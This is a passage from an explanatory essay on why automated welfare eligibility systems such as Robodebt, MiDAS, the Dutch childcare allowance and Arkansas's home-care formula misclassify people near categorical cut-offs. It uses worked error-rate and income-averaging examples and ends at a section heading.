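# Why automated eligibility systems fail people near categorical thresholds

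## How benefit systems turn circumstances into categories

An automated eligibility system is software that a public agency uses to decide who receives a welfare benefit, how much they receive, or whether they must pay some of it back. Nearly all the circumstances it assesses vary by degree. People earn a little more or a little less, work longer hours in December than in January, or need a little help on some mornings and two helpers on others. The system sorts these circumstances into a few categories, such as entitled or not entitled, fraud or no fraud, or one of a few fixed amounts of care.

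Four systems that did a poor job of turning people's circumstances into categories have long public records: Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid social security; the Dutch childcare allowance; MiDAS, which handled unemployment insurance in Michigan; and the formula Arkansas used to allot hours of home care.

### The path of a claim

Rosa, an invented claimant, has lost a full-time job, works a few shifts a week in a café and applies for a benefit that tops up low earnings. The World Bank (2025) lists the agency's tasks as outreach, registration, eligibility checks, delivery and ongoing support. At registration, Rosa states who she is, who lives with her and what she earns, and a form turns her answers into database fields. Every later step uses these fields. If the form has one box for weekly earnings and Rosa's earnings differ every week, she still has to enter one figure.

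The next step is data matching. Software compares Rosa's answers with records that other bodies hold about her, typically the tax office or her employer. Staff could not do this by hand for hundreds of thousands of people, so agencies tend to introduce automation at this step. Robodebt also matched data, but long after people had received their payments. The Federal Court of Australia explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that the scheme compared income figures from the tax office with what people had earlier reported to Centrelink, the agency that pays social security.

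Software can take over the decision even where people still gather the facts. Arkansas nurses used to visit applicants, ask questions and set the weekly hours of care themselves. From 2016, according to *ARChoices*, a Legal Aid of Arkansas guide for people whose care the state had cut, the nurses still asked more than 280 questions, but an algorithm set the hours. The nurses had lost the override, an official's legal and practical power to replace the system's result.

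The agency then sends Rosa a notice of the outcome and the deadline for contesting it, which is 30 days in Arkansas. Payments may start before the agency has checked much of her claim. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, found that the Dutch tax administration, which ran the childcare allowance, had inadequate computer systems until 2011 and could verify claims only after awarding them, sometimes five years later. If a late check suggests that the agency paid too much, it may demand the money back. Recovery puts Rosa in a much worse position than applying did, because she has already spent the money and has to find old payslips to show that she was entitled to it.

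An agency can automate one of these steps or almost all of them. Of the four, Michigan automated the longest sequence of steps. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes a process in which software flagged a claim, sent questionnaires, made a determination, issued a fraud notice and began collecting. The same court noted in another opinion that collection included intercepting tax refunds and taking money from wages. Staff could perform any of these stages except generating the questionnaire, but the process could run without them.

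### Cut-offs, tapers and cliffs

Suppose Rosa's benefit pays 100 a week to anyone who earns less than 200. The 200 is a cut-off, the value of a measured quantity at which a decision changes. This cut-off also creates a cliff, where a tiny change in circumstances removes a large amount of benefit at once. Rosa ends the week with 299 if she earns 199, but with only 201 if she earns 201, and she would then have to earn 299 to make up the difference. A legislature can avoid the drop by writing a taper, a rule that withdraws the benefit gradually as income rises. In Rosa's case, a taper could take away 50 for every 100 she earns above 200.

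| Weekly earnings (invented) | Benefit with a cliff | Earnings plus benefit | Benefit with a taper | Earnings plus benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 100 | 299 | 100 | 299 |
| 201 | 0 | 201 | 99.50 | 300.50 |
| 300 | 0 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The taper also limits the effect of measurement error, which is the difference between a person's true circumstances and what the system records. If the records overstate Rosa's earnings by 10, she loses at most 5 under the taper. Under the cliff, she loses the whole 100 if the error moves her recorded earnings over the threshold, and nothing otherwise. An agency makes a wrongful denial when it refuses, cuts or reclaims a benefit to which the person was entitled, and a wrongful award when it pays someone who was not entitled.

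A tapered benefit still has cut-offs. Rosa's has one at 200, where the withdrawal begins, and another at 400, where the benefit ends. Before calculating the amount, the agency also has to settle yes-or-no questions to which no taper applies, such as whether she lives in the country.

Some benefits change in steps. Arkansas sorted people into 23 groups and assigned each a set number of hours of care, so a person who moved from one group to the next could gain or lose a block of hours at once. US states also set a cut-off for receiving any care at home, called the level of care, which is the degree of need a state requires before it pays. Some conditions are also all-or-nothing, so a person who falls short in any way loses the whole benefit. Dutch parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and according to the Dutch House of Representatives, a parent who had paid only some of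 that share could lose the entire allowance.

### Borderline claimants

A claimant is borderline when their true circumstances are close enough to a cut-off that ordinary error or doubt could change the decision. Someone who earns 60 a week is not borderline for Rosa's benefit, because a clerical error of 10 would not change the outcome. Claimants are borderline for different reasons, and what helps one may not help another.

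The measurement is often uncertain. Rosa earns a steady 195, but her employer's file lists 205, perhaps because it counts a refunded bus fare as pay. A payslip will establish the true figure.

When circumstances fluctuate, eligibility can remain unclear even if every figure is exact. Say Rosa earns 120 one week and 300 the next. If each week is assessed separately, she qualifies for 100 in the first week and nothing in the second. If the 420 is spread evenly, she appears to earn 210 in both weeks, which is over the limit, and the 100 she received looks like an overpayment. This is income averaging, which spreads income reported for a long period evenly over the shorter periods on which entitlement depends. Robodebt did this with tax data. The Federal Court of Australia thought it should have been obvious to the people in charge that many recipients have no stable income, because their work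 may be casual, part-time, sessional or intermittent. Payslips help Rosa only if the rule specifies which period counts and the payslips cover that period.

Some categories are themselves vague. The Arkansas assessment generally scored a person's ability on a scale from 0 (independent) to 6 (total dependence), with 3 for "limited assistance" and 4 for "extensive assistance". If a man gets out of bed with a carer's arm behind his back, two competent nurses could agree on every detail of what they saw and still score him differently. A better instrument wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because there is no true score to find. A stricter definition helps up to a point, but it mostly moves the doubt elsewhere. If "extensive" is defined as more than half the effort, the nurses will disagree about what half the effort looks like.

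Real cases mix these. A person with multiple sclerosis may have good weeks and bad ones, and a nurse who visits in a good week must still choose between 3 and 4.

An agency can treat people near a cut-off separately by setting a review band, a range around the cut-off in which an official examines each case more fully instead of the software deciding it automatically. With a band from 180 to 220, an official would review Rosa's case whether the system used her misrecorded 205 or her averaged 210.

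### Written rules and learned scores

In a rule-based system, people write out every condition and the program applies them, such as "if earnings are below 200, pay 100." Statutes rarely supply enough detail for this, so somebody has to write a specification, the exact statement of what the system must compute, including what it must do when the facts are uncertain. The part about uncertainty is easy to leave out. If it is missing, then when an employer's file and a claimant's form disagree, the program does whatever the programmer happened to leave as the default.

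Developers build a learned system by giving a statistical procedure past applications, each marked correct or incorrect. The procedure identifies which features tended to go with the incorrect ones. In benefit administration, the result is usually a risk score that the agency uses to choose which claims to investigate. The Dutch tax administration used a model of this type with several dozen indicators, and staff checked the selected applications by hand. Someone still has to set the cut-off score that triggers a check, but claimants cannot look up their score as they can look up their income on a payslip.

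Of the four cases, only the Dutch one involved a learned model, and even there officials applied written rules to determine how much parents had to repay. Robodebt relied mainly on division and comparison. The 16-page Arkansas algorithm sorted people by their answers. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and said that it operated on "logic trees", which are chains of if-then questions. A summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit appeal in the same dispute, describes the software in the same way. Machine learning therefore cannot be what these failures had in common, and a ban on it would not have applied to Robodebt, MiDAS or the Arkansas formula.

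### The four cases

All four ended in court, in a parliamentary inquiry, or both. In June 2026 an Australian judge approved a Robodebt settlement of A$548.5 million, on top of an earlier A$112 million (The New Daily, 2026). The Michigan Court of Claims gave final approval to a $20 million settlement (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024), which covered about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). The Dutch state pays each parent it recognises as a victim at least €30,000. The average award is about €40,400, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's progress report on the compensation scheme (*Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). In May 2018 an Arkansas state court barred the formula because the Department of Human Services had not given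 proper public notice of it, according to the department's website (Arkansas DHS).

| Place and programme | Years | What the software did | What people lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, social security (Robodebt) | July 2015 to November 2019 | Matched tax data with reported income to identify debts | About A$751 million, collected from about 381,000 people; unlawful demands on about 433,000 came to at least A$1.763 billion (Federal Court of Australia) |
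| Netherlands, childcare allowance | 2005 to October 2019 | Selected applications for extra checks | Often a whole year's allowance, in some cases cars or homes (Dutch House of Representatives); 43,753 parents had victim status by the end of 2025 (Dutch Ministry of Finance) |
| Michigan, unemployment insurance (MiDAS) | Late 2013 to August 2015 | Flagged suspected fraud, decided cases and collected money | Benefits, wages and tax refunds; about 40,000 people faced false accusations (Carr) |
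| Arkansas, Medicaid care at home (ARChoices) | January 2016 to May 2018 | Sorted people into groups with fixed hours of care | Hours of care, for 47% of beneficiaries or about 4,000 people (Legal Aid of Arkansas) |

These headcounts should not be used to rank the cases. The Australian figure covers everyone from whom the government claimed a debt without a legal basis, including any who had been overpaid. The Dutch figure depends on parents having come forward, as about 69,600 did. Michigan Public's *State review* gives 53,633 fraud flags and reports that the state found 93% of the flags it re-examined to be wrong, but it re-examined only some of them. The Arkansas number comes from the state's review in May 2016 and counts everyone whose hours fell, rightly or wrongly. Some people's hours rose, and Legal Aid, which sued the state over the formula, says that officials never provided data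 on how large the increases or cuts were.

Money is a poor measure of the harm. Carr describes foreclosures and bankruptcies in Michigan, and people who were still failing credit checks years later. A mother told the Australian court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded repayment of a debt she says he did not owe.

### Why legislatures use cut-offs

Legislatures keep writing cut-offs because the alternatives also have serious faults. With a published limit of 200, Rosa can work out what an extra shift will cost her before accepting it, and a finance ministry can estimate next year's bill. Neither is possible if officials weigh each claimant's whole situation afresh every month.

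Discretion also treats people unequally. Before 2013 an Arkansas nurse asked about 30 questions and then decided the hours, and nurses probably did not all give the same person the same hours. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would adopt an objective tool. After the court barred the formula, a federal official wrote that Arkansas could not let nurses use discretion in allocating hours, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Equal treatment is a real argument for a formula, but a formula guarantees the same hours only to people with the same recorded answers. The nurse doing the assessment still influences whether people with the same needs end up with the same answers.

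The bluntest argument for fixed rules is cost. In 2004 the Advisory Department of the Dutch Council of State recommended a hardship clause for the law that would govern the childcare allowance, so that the tax administration could depart from the standard rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused. As the parliamentary inquiry paraphrased its reasoning, the benefits office had so many payments to make that it "should operate like a machine", and exceptions would disrupt it. Fixed rules are cheap per decision, but wrong decisions also cost money. The New Daily puts the cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds the A$1.763 billion in debts that the court found it had unlawfully claimed.

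At most, these reasons justify having a cut-off, not applying it in every case. A rule can settle the great majority of claims by the number and still let an official depart from it when the result is plainly harsh. The burden of allowing exceptions depends on how many such cases there are. The Dutch House of Representatives considered adding a hardship clause itself but dropped the idea, and parliament passed the law without one.

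## Why errors concentrate at a cut-off

The error in Rosa's pay record mattered only because her true earnings were close to the limit. An agency can use simple arithmetic to predict how many people its system will put on the wrong side of a cut-off, and roughly who they will be.

### The chance of landing on the wrong side

Take an invented benefit that pays for care at home if a person scores 20 points or more on a scale of need. A nurse's assessment gives the true score plus some error. Suppose the errors average zero and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation s, so that about two-thirds of them are smaller than s. If someone's true score lies at distance d from the cut-off, the assessment puts them on the wrong side only when the error points towards the cut-off and is larger than d. The probability of that is

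Φ(−|d|/s)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation one falls below x.

Suppose the error in assessment scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A woman whose true score is half a point above the line has a 37% chance of being wrongly denied, compared with 2% for a man whose true score is three points above it. Both are entitled, and the same nurse may have assessed them with the same care.

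To find the share of all claimants who end up on the wrong side, add up these chances over every distance. Suppose claimants lie evenly around the cut-off with density f, the share of all claimants per point of the scale. A thin strip of width dx at distance x holds f·dx of the claimants, and a fraction Φ(−x/s) of them are misplaced. Counting both sides of the line and substituting u = x/s gives

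2f ∫₀^∞ Φ(−x/s) dx = 2sf ∫₀^∞ Φ(−u) du = 2sf/√(2π) ≈ 0.8·s·f

The last integral is the average of a standard normal variable with its negative values set to zero, which is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. If each one-point band near the line contains 6% of claimants, the system misplaces 0.8 × 1.5 × 0.06, or about 7%, of all claimants.

The density f has to be even only within about three standard deviations of the line, since hardly anyone further away is at risk. This condition can fail when a limit is public, because some people turn down a shift to stay just below it, which makes f higher on that side. The formula also covers only ordinary error. If the tax office attaches a stranger's wages to Rosa's file, she can end up on the wrong side however far she is from the line.

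An agency never sees true scores. But if claimants' true scores are evenly spread, the calculation also works in reverse, so someone with a recorded score of 20.5 has a 37% chance of a true score below 20. The agency can therefore identify doubtful decisions, but it can't tell which of them are wrong.

### What an accuracy figure hides

An agency that misclassifies 7% of claimants can report 93% accuracy, but that figure doesn't show where the errors fall. In the invented example, 18% of claimants have true scores within 1.5 points of the cut-off. The system misclassifies nearly a third of them, and these cases make up 79% of all its errors. The 64% of claimants more than three points from the cut-off account for 2% of the errors.

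Overall accuracy can improve even when nothing changes for the people at risk. If the number of applications doubles and all the new applicants score far from 20 points, the share of applicants near the cut-off (f) halves and accuracy rises above 96%, but the woman half a point above the cut-off still has a 37% chance of losing her care.

The expected harm from an error is its probability multiplied by the loss it causes. Suppose the errors in Rosa's recorded earnings have a standard deviation of 10. If she earns 195 a week, there is a 31% chance that her records show more than 200. Under the cliff, she then loses the whole 100, so her expected loss is 31 a week. Under the taper, the chance is the same, but she loses only half of the recorded excess over 200, so her expected loss is about 1 a week.

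A taper spreads the losses from errors over more people and makes each loss smaller. Suppose every record overstates earnings by 10. Under the cliff, everyone who earns between 190 and 200 loses 100. Under the taper, each person loses at most 5, but the losses affect people across a range of earnings about 200 wide. If claimants are spread evenly over the whole range, the total wrongly withheld is the same. The case for the taper is that one person who loses 100 may miss the rent, while twenty people who lose 5 each probably won't.

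### Moving the line

An agency concerned about wrongful denials might pay people whose recorded scores are slightly below 20, reasoning that some of them have true scores that qualify. The table shows what happens in the invented example when the agency applies a different cut-off to the recorded score but the legal test stays at 20 true points.

| Cut-off applied to the recorded score | Wrongful denials (% of claimants) | Wrongful awards (% of claimants) | Total |
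|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.08 | 18.08 | 18.16 |
| 18.5 | 0.75 | 9.75 | 10.50 |
| 20 | 3.59 | 3.59 | 7.18 |
| 21.5 | 9.75 | 0.75 | 10.50 |

Moving the cut-off in either direction makes one error rarer and the other more common, and increases the total. Neither error ever reaches zero. To reduce both at once, the agency has to measure more accurately. Averaging the scores of two nurses whose scoring errors are independent would cut the total from about 7% to 5%, but would require a second visit.

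The right target depends on how bad each kind of error is, so it isn't necessarily the lowest total number of errors. If a legislature considers a wrongful denial four times as bad as a wrongful award, the agency should pay anyone with at least a one-in-five chance of being entitled, which here means a recorded score of about 18.7 or more. Statisticians can't supply that ratio, because it is a judgement about how much public money to risk to spare someone a wrongful refusal. An agency that applies the legal cut-off directly to the recorded score has in effect chosen a ratio.

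### How many real claimants are borderline

Raw approval rates cannot show how many applicants are near the cut-off. In fiscal 2024, Kentucky's disability office allowed 32.7% of initial claims and New Hampshire's allowed 48.6%, according to *Social Security Disability and Supplemental Security Income (SSI) Disability Claims Allowance Rates* (2024) from NOSSCR, an association of claimants' representatives. Both states apply the same federal test, but their applicants may differ in age, health and past work.

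Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, compared applicants within the same office. They studied US Social Security Disability Insurance, which pays people whose impairments prevent substantial work, and linked 2.2 million applications from 2005 and 2006 to the roughly 8,700 examiners who made the first decisions. Computers generally gave each new file to the next available examiner, so whether an applicant got a strict or lenient one was largely luck. For each applicant, the researchers calculated the examiner's allowance rate, the share of other applicants' claims that the examiner had allowed. After adjusting for the office, the type of impairment and other characteristics, they found that having an examiner with an allowance rate 10 percentage points higher raised an applicant's chance of eventually receiving the benefit by 2.3 percentage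 points.

They extended that slope from the strictest possible examiner to the most lenient and estimated that 23% of applicants were marginal, meaning that whether they ever received the benefit, even after appeals, depended on their first examiner. Another 57% would have received it with any examiner, and 20% never would have. At the first decision, before any appeals, the marginal share was 60%.

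The 23% figure depends heavily on a few extreme examiners. Without the strictest and the most lenient 1%, it falls to just under 11%, and if every applicant had been assigned an average examiner from the same office, only about 2% of final outcomes would have changed. So many applicants were close enough to the cut-off for some examiner to disagree, but far fewer would have had a different result from a typical examiner. Maestas and colleagues also note that disagreement doesn't show which decision was wrong. The marginal applicants tended to be younger and to have low past earnings, and they more often had mental impairments.

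An office's official accuracy rate can be very high even if its examiners often disagree. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FY 2024* puts the accuracy of initial disability decisions at 97.8%, which probably reflects how the agency counts errors. Reviewers check a sample of files, and under the agency's *DDS Quality Performance Standards* (2024), a case counts against the office if correcting it changes the decision, or if the office leaves a faulty case uncorrected for too long. If the evidence in a borderline file could support either decision, a reviewer may well pass it whichever way the examiner decided.

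Inferring the error rate from appeals would be just as misleading. NOSSCR's *Daily Dose of Data from SSA* (2025) reports that judges allowed 51% of the claims they heard in 2024, but people who reach a hearing are not typical of those refused. They can bring new evidence, and some have become sicker while waiting.

### When assessors see the same person

Examiners mostly work from files. Researchers can estimate s more directly by having several doctors assess the same claimant. HealthDay's *Doctors' Opinions Vary Widely on Approval of Disability Benefits* (2017) reports on a review in *The BMJ* of 23 such studies from 12 countries. In 63% of the studies, the review found only low to moderate agreement about claimants' ability to work. Agreement was better where the doctors used a standardised method.

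Regina Kunz, who led the review, also worked with colleagues in Switzerland to improve agreement by training psychiatrists to ask real disability claimants about their jobs and what they could still do at work (Kunz, von Allmen et al., 2019, *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability*). One psychiatrist interviewed each claimant, three others watched a video of the interview, and all four independently rated the person's remaining work capacity from 0 to 100%. In the first study, of 30 claimants, the standard error of measurement, which corresponds to s, was 24.6 percentage points. In the second, of 40 claimants, the psychiatrists received more intensive training and used it much sooner afterward, and the standard error was 19.4 points.

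For a hypothetical benefit limited to people whose work capacity is below 50%, the formula gives a claimant with a true capacity of 40% a 34% chance of wrongful denial with the first study's error and a 30% chance with the second's. Three-quarters of the psychiatrists in a Swiss survey wanted two assessors to differ by no more than 25 points. For 95% of comparisons to meet that limit, s would have to be about 9, and the claimant's chance of wrongful denial would be 13%.

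The bell curve is only a rough fit here. With errors of 24.6 and 19.4, we would expect about 53% and 64% of paired ratings to fall within 25 points of each other, but Kunz and colleagues found 62% and 74%. The psychiatrists' ratings must have been close more often than a bell curve predicts, and further apart in the remaining cases. The improvement between the two studies is uncertain evidence that training helped, because the researchers did not randomly assign psychiatrists to the two studies.

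*Inter-doctor variations in the assessment of functional incapacities by insurance physicians* found milder variation in the Netherlands, where doctors' individual characteristics and opinions had very little influence on disability assessments. Systematic differences between the doctors remained, but they were no larger than those found in ordinary medical practice. Poor agreement between doctors is therefore not fixed, and clearer guidelines might reduce it. But training doctors cannot bring s to zero, and a learned model adds another source of variation, because retraining it can change a person's score when nothing about the person has changed.

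### When there is no true score

The formula measures error from a true score, but work capacity may not have one. The protocol for the Swiss studies, *Use of a structured functional evaluation process for independent medical evaluations*, notes that "work incapacity" has no independent reference standard. Researchers can measure how far psychiatrists differ from one another, but they cannot check the psychiatrists' judgments against a correct answer. Averaging the judgments of a hundred psychiatrists would produce a very stable number, but that number could still measure something the law has never defined.

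The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a general account of this problem. He argued that legal rules have a core of plain meaning, but that whether a rule applies often depends on how far a general word reaches. Bix (1991) discusses the example of a sign that bans vehicles from a park. The ban plainly covers cars, but people will be unsure whether "vehicle" includes some other things on wheels. Hart called this the open texture of rules, and thought officials had to use discretion in at least some of the doubtful cases because the law had not decided them.

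An English case from 1951 shows that knowing the facts may not settle whether a rule applies. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it down the road behind his tractor, when the law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. Magistrates acquitted him, but an appeal court disagreed. As Timothy Endicott explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, the higher court reasoned that the law was meant to protect road surfaces and that iron wheels would damage them whatever they carried. The courts differed over how to weigh the law's purpose against the principle that criminal liability should be clear, and more facts about the coop would not have resolved that.

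Vagueness also has a form that is harder to resolve. A new tyre isn't bald, and losing one molecule of rubber never seems to make it bald, yet tyres do go bald. Some philosophers hold that this happens at an exact molecule, but that nobody can know which one. Others hold that for tyres in the middle of the range, there is no answer to whether they are bald. There is a similar dispute in law, where Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, maintained that a question of legal rights virtually always has a right answer.

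Whether Dworkin is right makes little practical difference to the man who needs a carer's arm to get out of bed. Even if the law does settle whether that help is "extensive", someone has to argue for the answer from the purpose of the benefit, and no instrument can do that.

The Swiss data contain a possible example. In *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues (2026) looked at cases in which psychiatrists had given identical overall ratings of a claimant's functional limitations. Their judgements of remaining work capacity still ranged from 100% down to 5%. Some of this could reflect real differences, because the overall rating averages 13 abilities and very different people can have the same average, but this is unlikely to account for a range of 95 points. The psychiatrists also seem to have differed on how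 much limitation makes a person unable to work, and a better interview would not resolve that disagreement.

A legislature can replace a vague word with a number, such as a minimum tread depth for tyres. The doubt is then about measurement rather than meaning, and an agency can estimate and reduce it. But someone has to choose the number, and it will fit some people badly.

### Rules against discretion

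Suppose the law sets the income limit for a benefit at 200 a week. Rosa earns 205 and pays a babysitter 40 so that she can work, while her neighbour earns 195 and has no such expense. The system records both incomes correctly, pays the neighbour and refuses Rosa. If the benefit exists to help people who are short of money, it has gone to the better-off of the two, but under the definitions used so far this is not a wrongful denial, because Rosa's income is over the legal limit.

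Frederick Schauer defended rules in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), but accepted that any rule, because it is a generalisation, will sometimes give an answer that its own purpose would not support. He argued that officials told to do whatever the purpose requires will also misjudge some cases, including some that a crude rule would have got right, so the crude rule may do better overall.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules, which get their content before people act, from standards, which get it afterwards, when an official decides what was "reasonable" or "careless". A good rule is expensive to work out, but a legislature does it only once, whereas under a standard somebody repeats the work for each case. Rules therefore cost less when the same question comes up very often, as it does in the US disability programmes, which completed more than 2.2 million initial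 claims in fiscal 2024. Kaplow also treated how detailed the law should be as a separate question, since a rule can be complicated. Rosa's babysitter may therefore be an argument for a rule that deducts childcare costs from earnings, without giving officials any discretion.

The case for discretion is that drafters cannot foresee every circumstance. They can deduct childcare once they have thought of it, but a person whom the rule fits badly will lose out every month until someone amends it. An official with power to depart from the rule could listen and correct the decision the same day. But the examiner and assessor studies show that discretion has its own s, so wider discretion gives some claimants a fairer hearing while making other outcomes depend on which official handles the case.

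Kaplow's argument for rules depends on how often cases recur, so it is weakest for unusual cases, where writing a rule in advance is not worth the effort. That favours settling clear cases by rule and keeping judgement for odd cases and for a review band around the cut-off, whose width depends partly on staffing. But officials also disagree most about borderline claimants, and one who overrules the first decision after rereading the same file only replaces one error with another of about the same size. The review has to add new evidence, such as a payslip or a second visit on a morning when the claimant's condition is bad, or a reason why the purpose of the benefit does or does not cover the case.

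## Income averaged over the wrong period

A payslip from the right fortnight can correct a doubtful decision about income. Under Robodebt, the Australian government left benefit recipients to find those payslips themselves, sometimes for work done five years earlier, and averaged their income if they couldn't.

Averaging can produce very large errors, unlike a nurse's scoring. It can record someone as earning 750 in a fortnight when they earned nothing, so it also harms people whose true income is far from a cut-off.

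### From a tax record to a debt

Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink every fortnight, and the law based each fortnight's payment on that fortnight's income. Employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker over a longer period, often the whole year. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, used the tax figures to check the fortnightly reports. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation by Australia's federal corruption watchdog, breaks the process into five steps:

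1. The department took a person's employment income for the year from tax-office records.
2. It divided that income evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to show that they had not under-reported.
5. If the person failed to show this, it demanded back the benefit that it had supposedly overpaid for that fortnight.

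According to the overview by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, the software usually spread income over the dates of a job if the employer had supplied them, but employers only had to specify the financial year. The department also added a 10% penalty to debts, apparently assuming that anyone with a debt must have failed to report a change in income. Some people logged on, saw that the employer and total were correct, and confirmed them. Nobody had warned them that the software would average that total and might bill them as a result. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), on the blog barnoldlaw, reproduces the overview.

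For years before Robodebt, the department matched tax data with benefit records and selected about 20,000 files a year for review, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply details. For Robodebt, the department planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. From September 2016, it sent 20,000 letters a week.

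About 60% of the people in the government's 2015 Robodebt pilots did not respond, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The pilots had therefore shown how often averaged income would decide the outcome. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

### When averaging gives the wrong answer

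Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight. The agency ignores the first $100 of income and reduces the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar above that, so the benefit reaches zero at an income of $1,100 a fortnight. Four people report their earnings correctly, and the agency pays them what the law allows. Later, it averages their income over the 26 fortnights of the year.

| Claimant (invented) | Earnings per fortnight | Average | Correctly paid | Averaging allows | Result |
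|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 0 for 13 fortnights on benefit, then 1,500 for 13 off benefit | 750 | 6,500 | 2,275 | False debt of 4,225 |
| Ben | 0 and 1,500 alternately, on benefit all year | 750 | 6,500 | 4,550 | False debt of 1,950 |
| Carla | 300 and 700 alternately, on benefit all year | 500 | 7,800 | 7,800 | No error |
| Dan | 0 and 200 alternately, on benefit all year | 100 | 12,350 | 13,000 | Error of 650 in his favour |

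Amira has no work for half the year, then finds a job and stops claiming. She was entitled to 500 in each fortnight on benefit, but her earnings averaged over the whole year are 750 a fortnight, which would entitle her to only 175. The agency concludes that it overpaid her by 325 in each of thirteen fortnights. With a 10% penalty, it would bill her 4,647.50 for six months in which she earned nothing.

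Ben's false debt arises because his benefit is already zero at 1,100, so earning another 400 doesn't reduce it further. Averaging moves that 400 into a fortnight when he earned nothing, where it reduces his benefit by 50 cents in the dollar, or 2,600 over 13 pairs of fortnights. A smaller error partly offsets this. The agency ignores the first 100 of income each fortnight, and averaging lets Ben use that allowance even in fortnights when he didn't work. This is worth 650 over the year, which leaves the false debt of 1,950. Dan gains in the same way, but he never earns anywhere near 1,100, so he has no loss to offset the gain.

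Carla earns between $100 and $1,100 every fortnight. Within that range, each extra dollar she earns reduces her benefit by 50 cents, so moving income from one fortnight to another doesn't change her total benefit.

To put this generally, let B(y) be the benefit due for a fortnight with income y. Over n fortnights, the law allows

B(y₁) + B(y₂) + … + B(yₙ)

while averaging allows n·B(ȳ), where ȳ is the average income. If all the incomes lie on one straight stretch of the schedule, B(y) = a − by for some fixed a and b, and both totals equal n(a − bȳ). For someone paid all year, averaging therefore goes wrong only when earnings cross a bend in the schedule, which here means 100 or 1,100. Crossing the upper bend produces false debts, and crossing the lower one produces errors in the claimant's favour.

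All this assumes that the agency subtracts apparent underpayments from apparent overpayments. If it counted only the fortnights in which the average was above the reported income, Ben's false debt would be 4,225, and even Carla would seem to owe 1,300.

When someone claims for only part of the year, averaging can fail even if all their earnings fall on the straight part of the benefit schedule. Suppose a woman earns 300 a fortnight while on benefit for half the year, then gets more shifts, earns 800 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her average is 550, which lowers her apparent entitlement from 400 to 275 a fortnight and creates a false debt of 1,625. Averaging gives the wrong entitlement whenever earnings on benefit differ from the annual average, unless both figures give the same benefit, as 0 and 100 do. The date a claim ends is also a cut-off. Her earnings after that date had no bearing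 on her entitlement, but averaging counted some of them as income from the period of her claim.

The same arithmetic can clear someone who did under-report. A man earns 700 a fortnight while on benefit for half the year but reports only 350, and he earns nothing in the other half. His average over the year is 350, which matches what he reported, so the agency finds no debt, although it overpaid him by 2,275.

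The taper in this schedule doesn't help Amira much, because her recorded income is wrong by 750 in the same direction every fortnight. Michigan's software also spread wages over weeks in which people may not have earned them.

### How steady recipients' earnings were

Averaging would have done little harm if most people on benefits had earned the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, examined whether their earnings were that steady in his *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), using government data on people who received any of five payments between 2010–11 and 2018–19. He wrote on Austaxpolicy that recipients of these payments made up about 91% of the people whose records Robodebt reviewed between 2016 and 2019.

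Among recipients who had income, less than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over a financial year. The share was around 5% for Newstart (the main unemployment payment) and Austudy (a payment for students), and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. More than 90% of people with variable income had periods when it differed from their average by over A$100 a fortnight, and more than 80% had periods when it differed by over A$200.

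Many people also claimed for only part of the year. About 783,000 people were receiving Newstart at the start of the 2015–16 financial year. During the year, about 500,000 entered the payment system and 325,000 left it. Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court, had worked full-time for six months, then given up full-time work to study on Austudy. The department averaged her pay over the whole year, so her false debt arose in much the same way as Amira's.

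Whiteford told ANU Reporter that parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual jobs. Some schemes let people keep more of their benefit when they took irregular work, but averaging then treated that irregularity as a sign of overpayment.

Unsteady income doesn't prove that a debt is false, as Carla's case shows, and Whiteford's percentages don't measure how inaccurate the debts were. Before the scheme began, the department had better evidence that averaged debts were unreliable. In 2014, it compared them with amounts that staff had calculated manually, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The comparison doesn't show how large the differences were either, but it left the department with little reason to trust an averaged debt.

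The agency later gave out figures that sounded much better. It said that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. Both sides were too generous to the system, because the 80% included debts based only on averaged income and so couldn't show how many debts were correct.

### The legal advice

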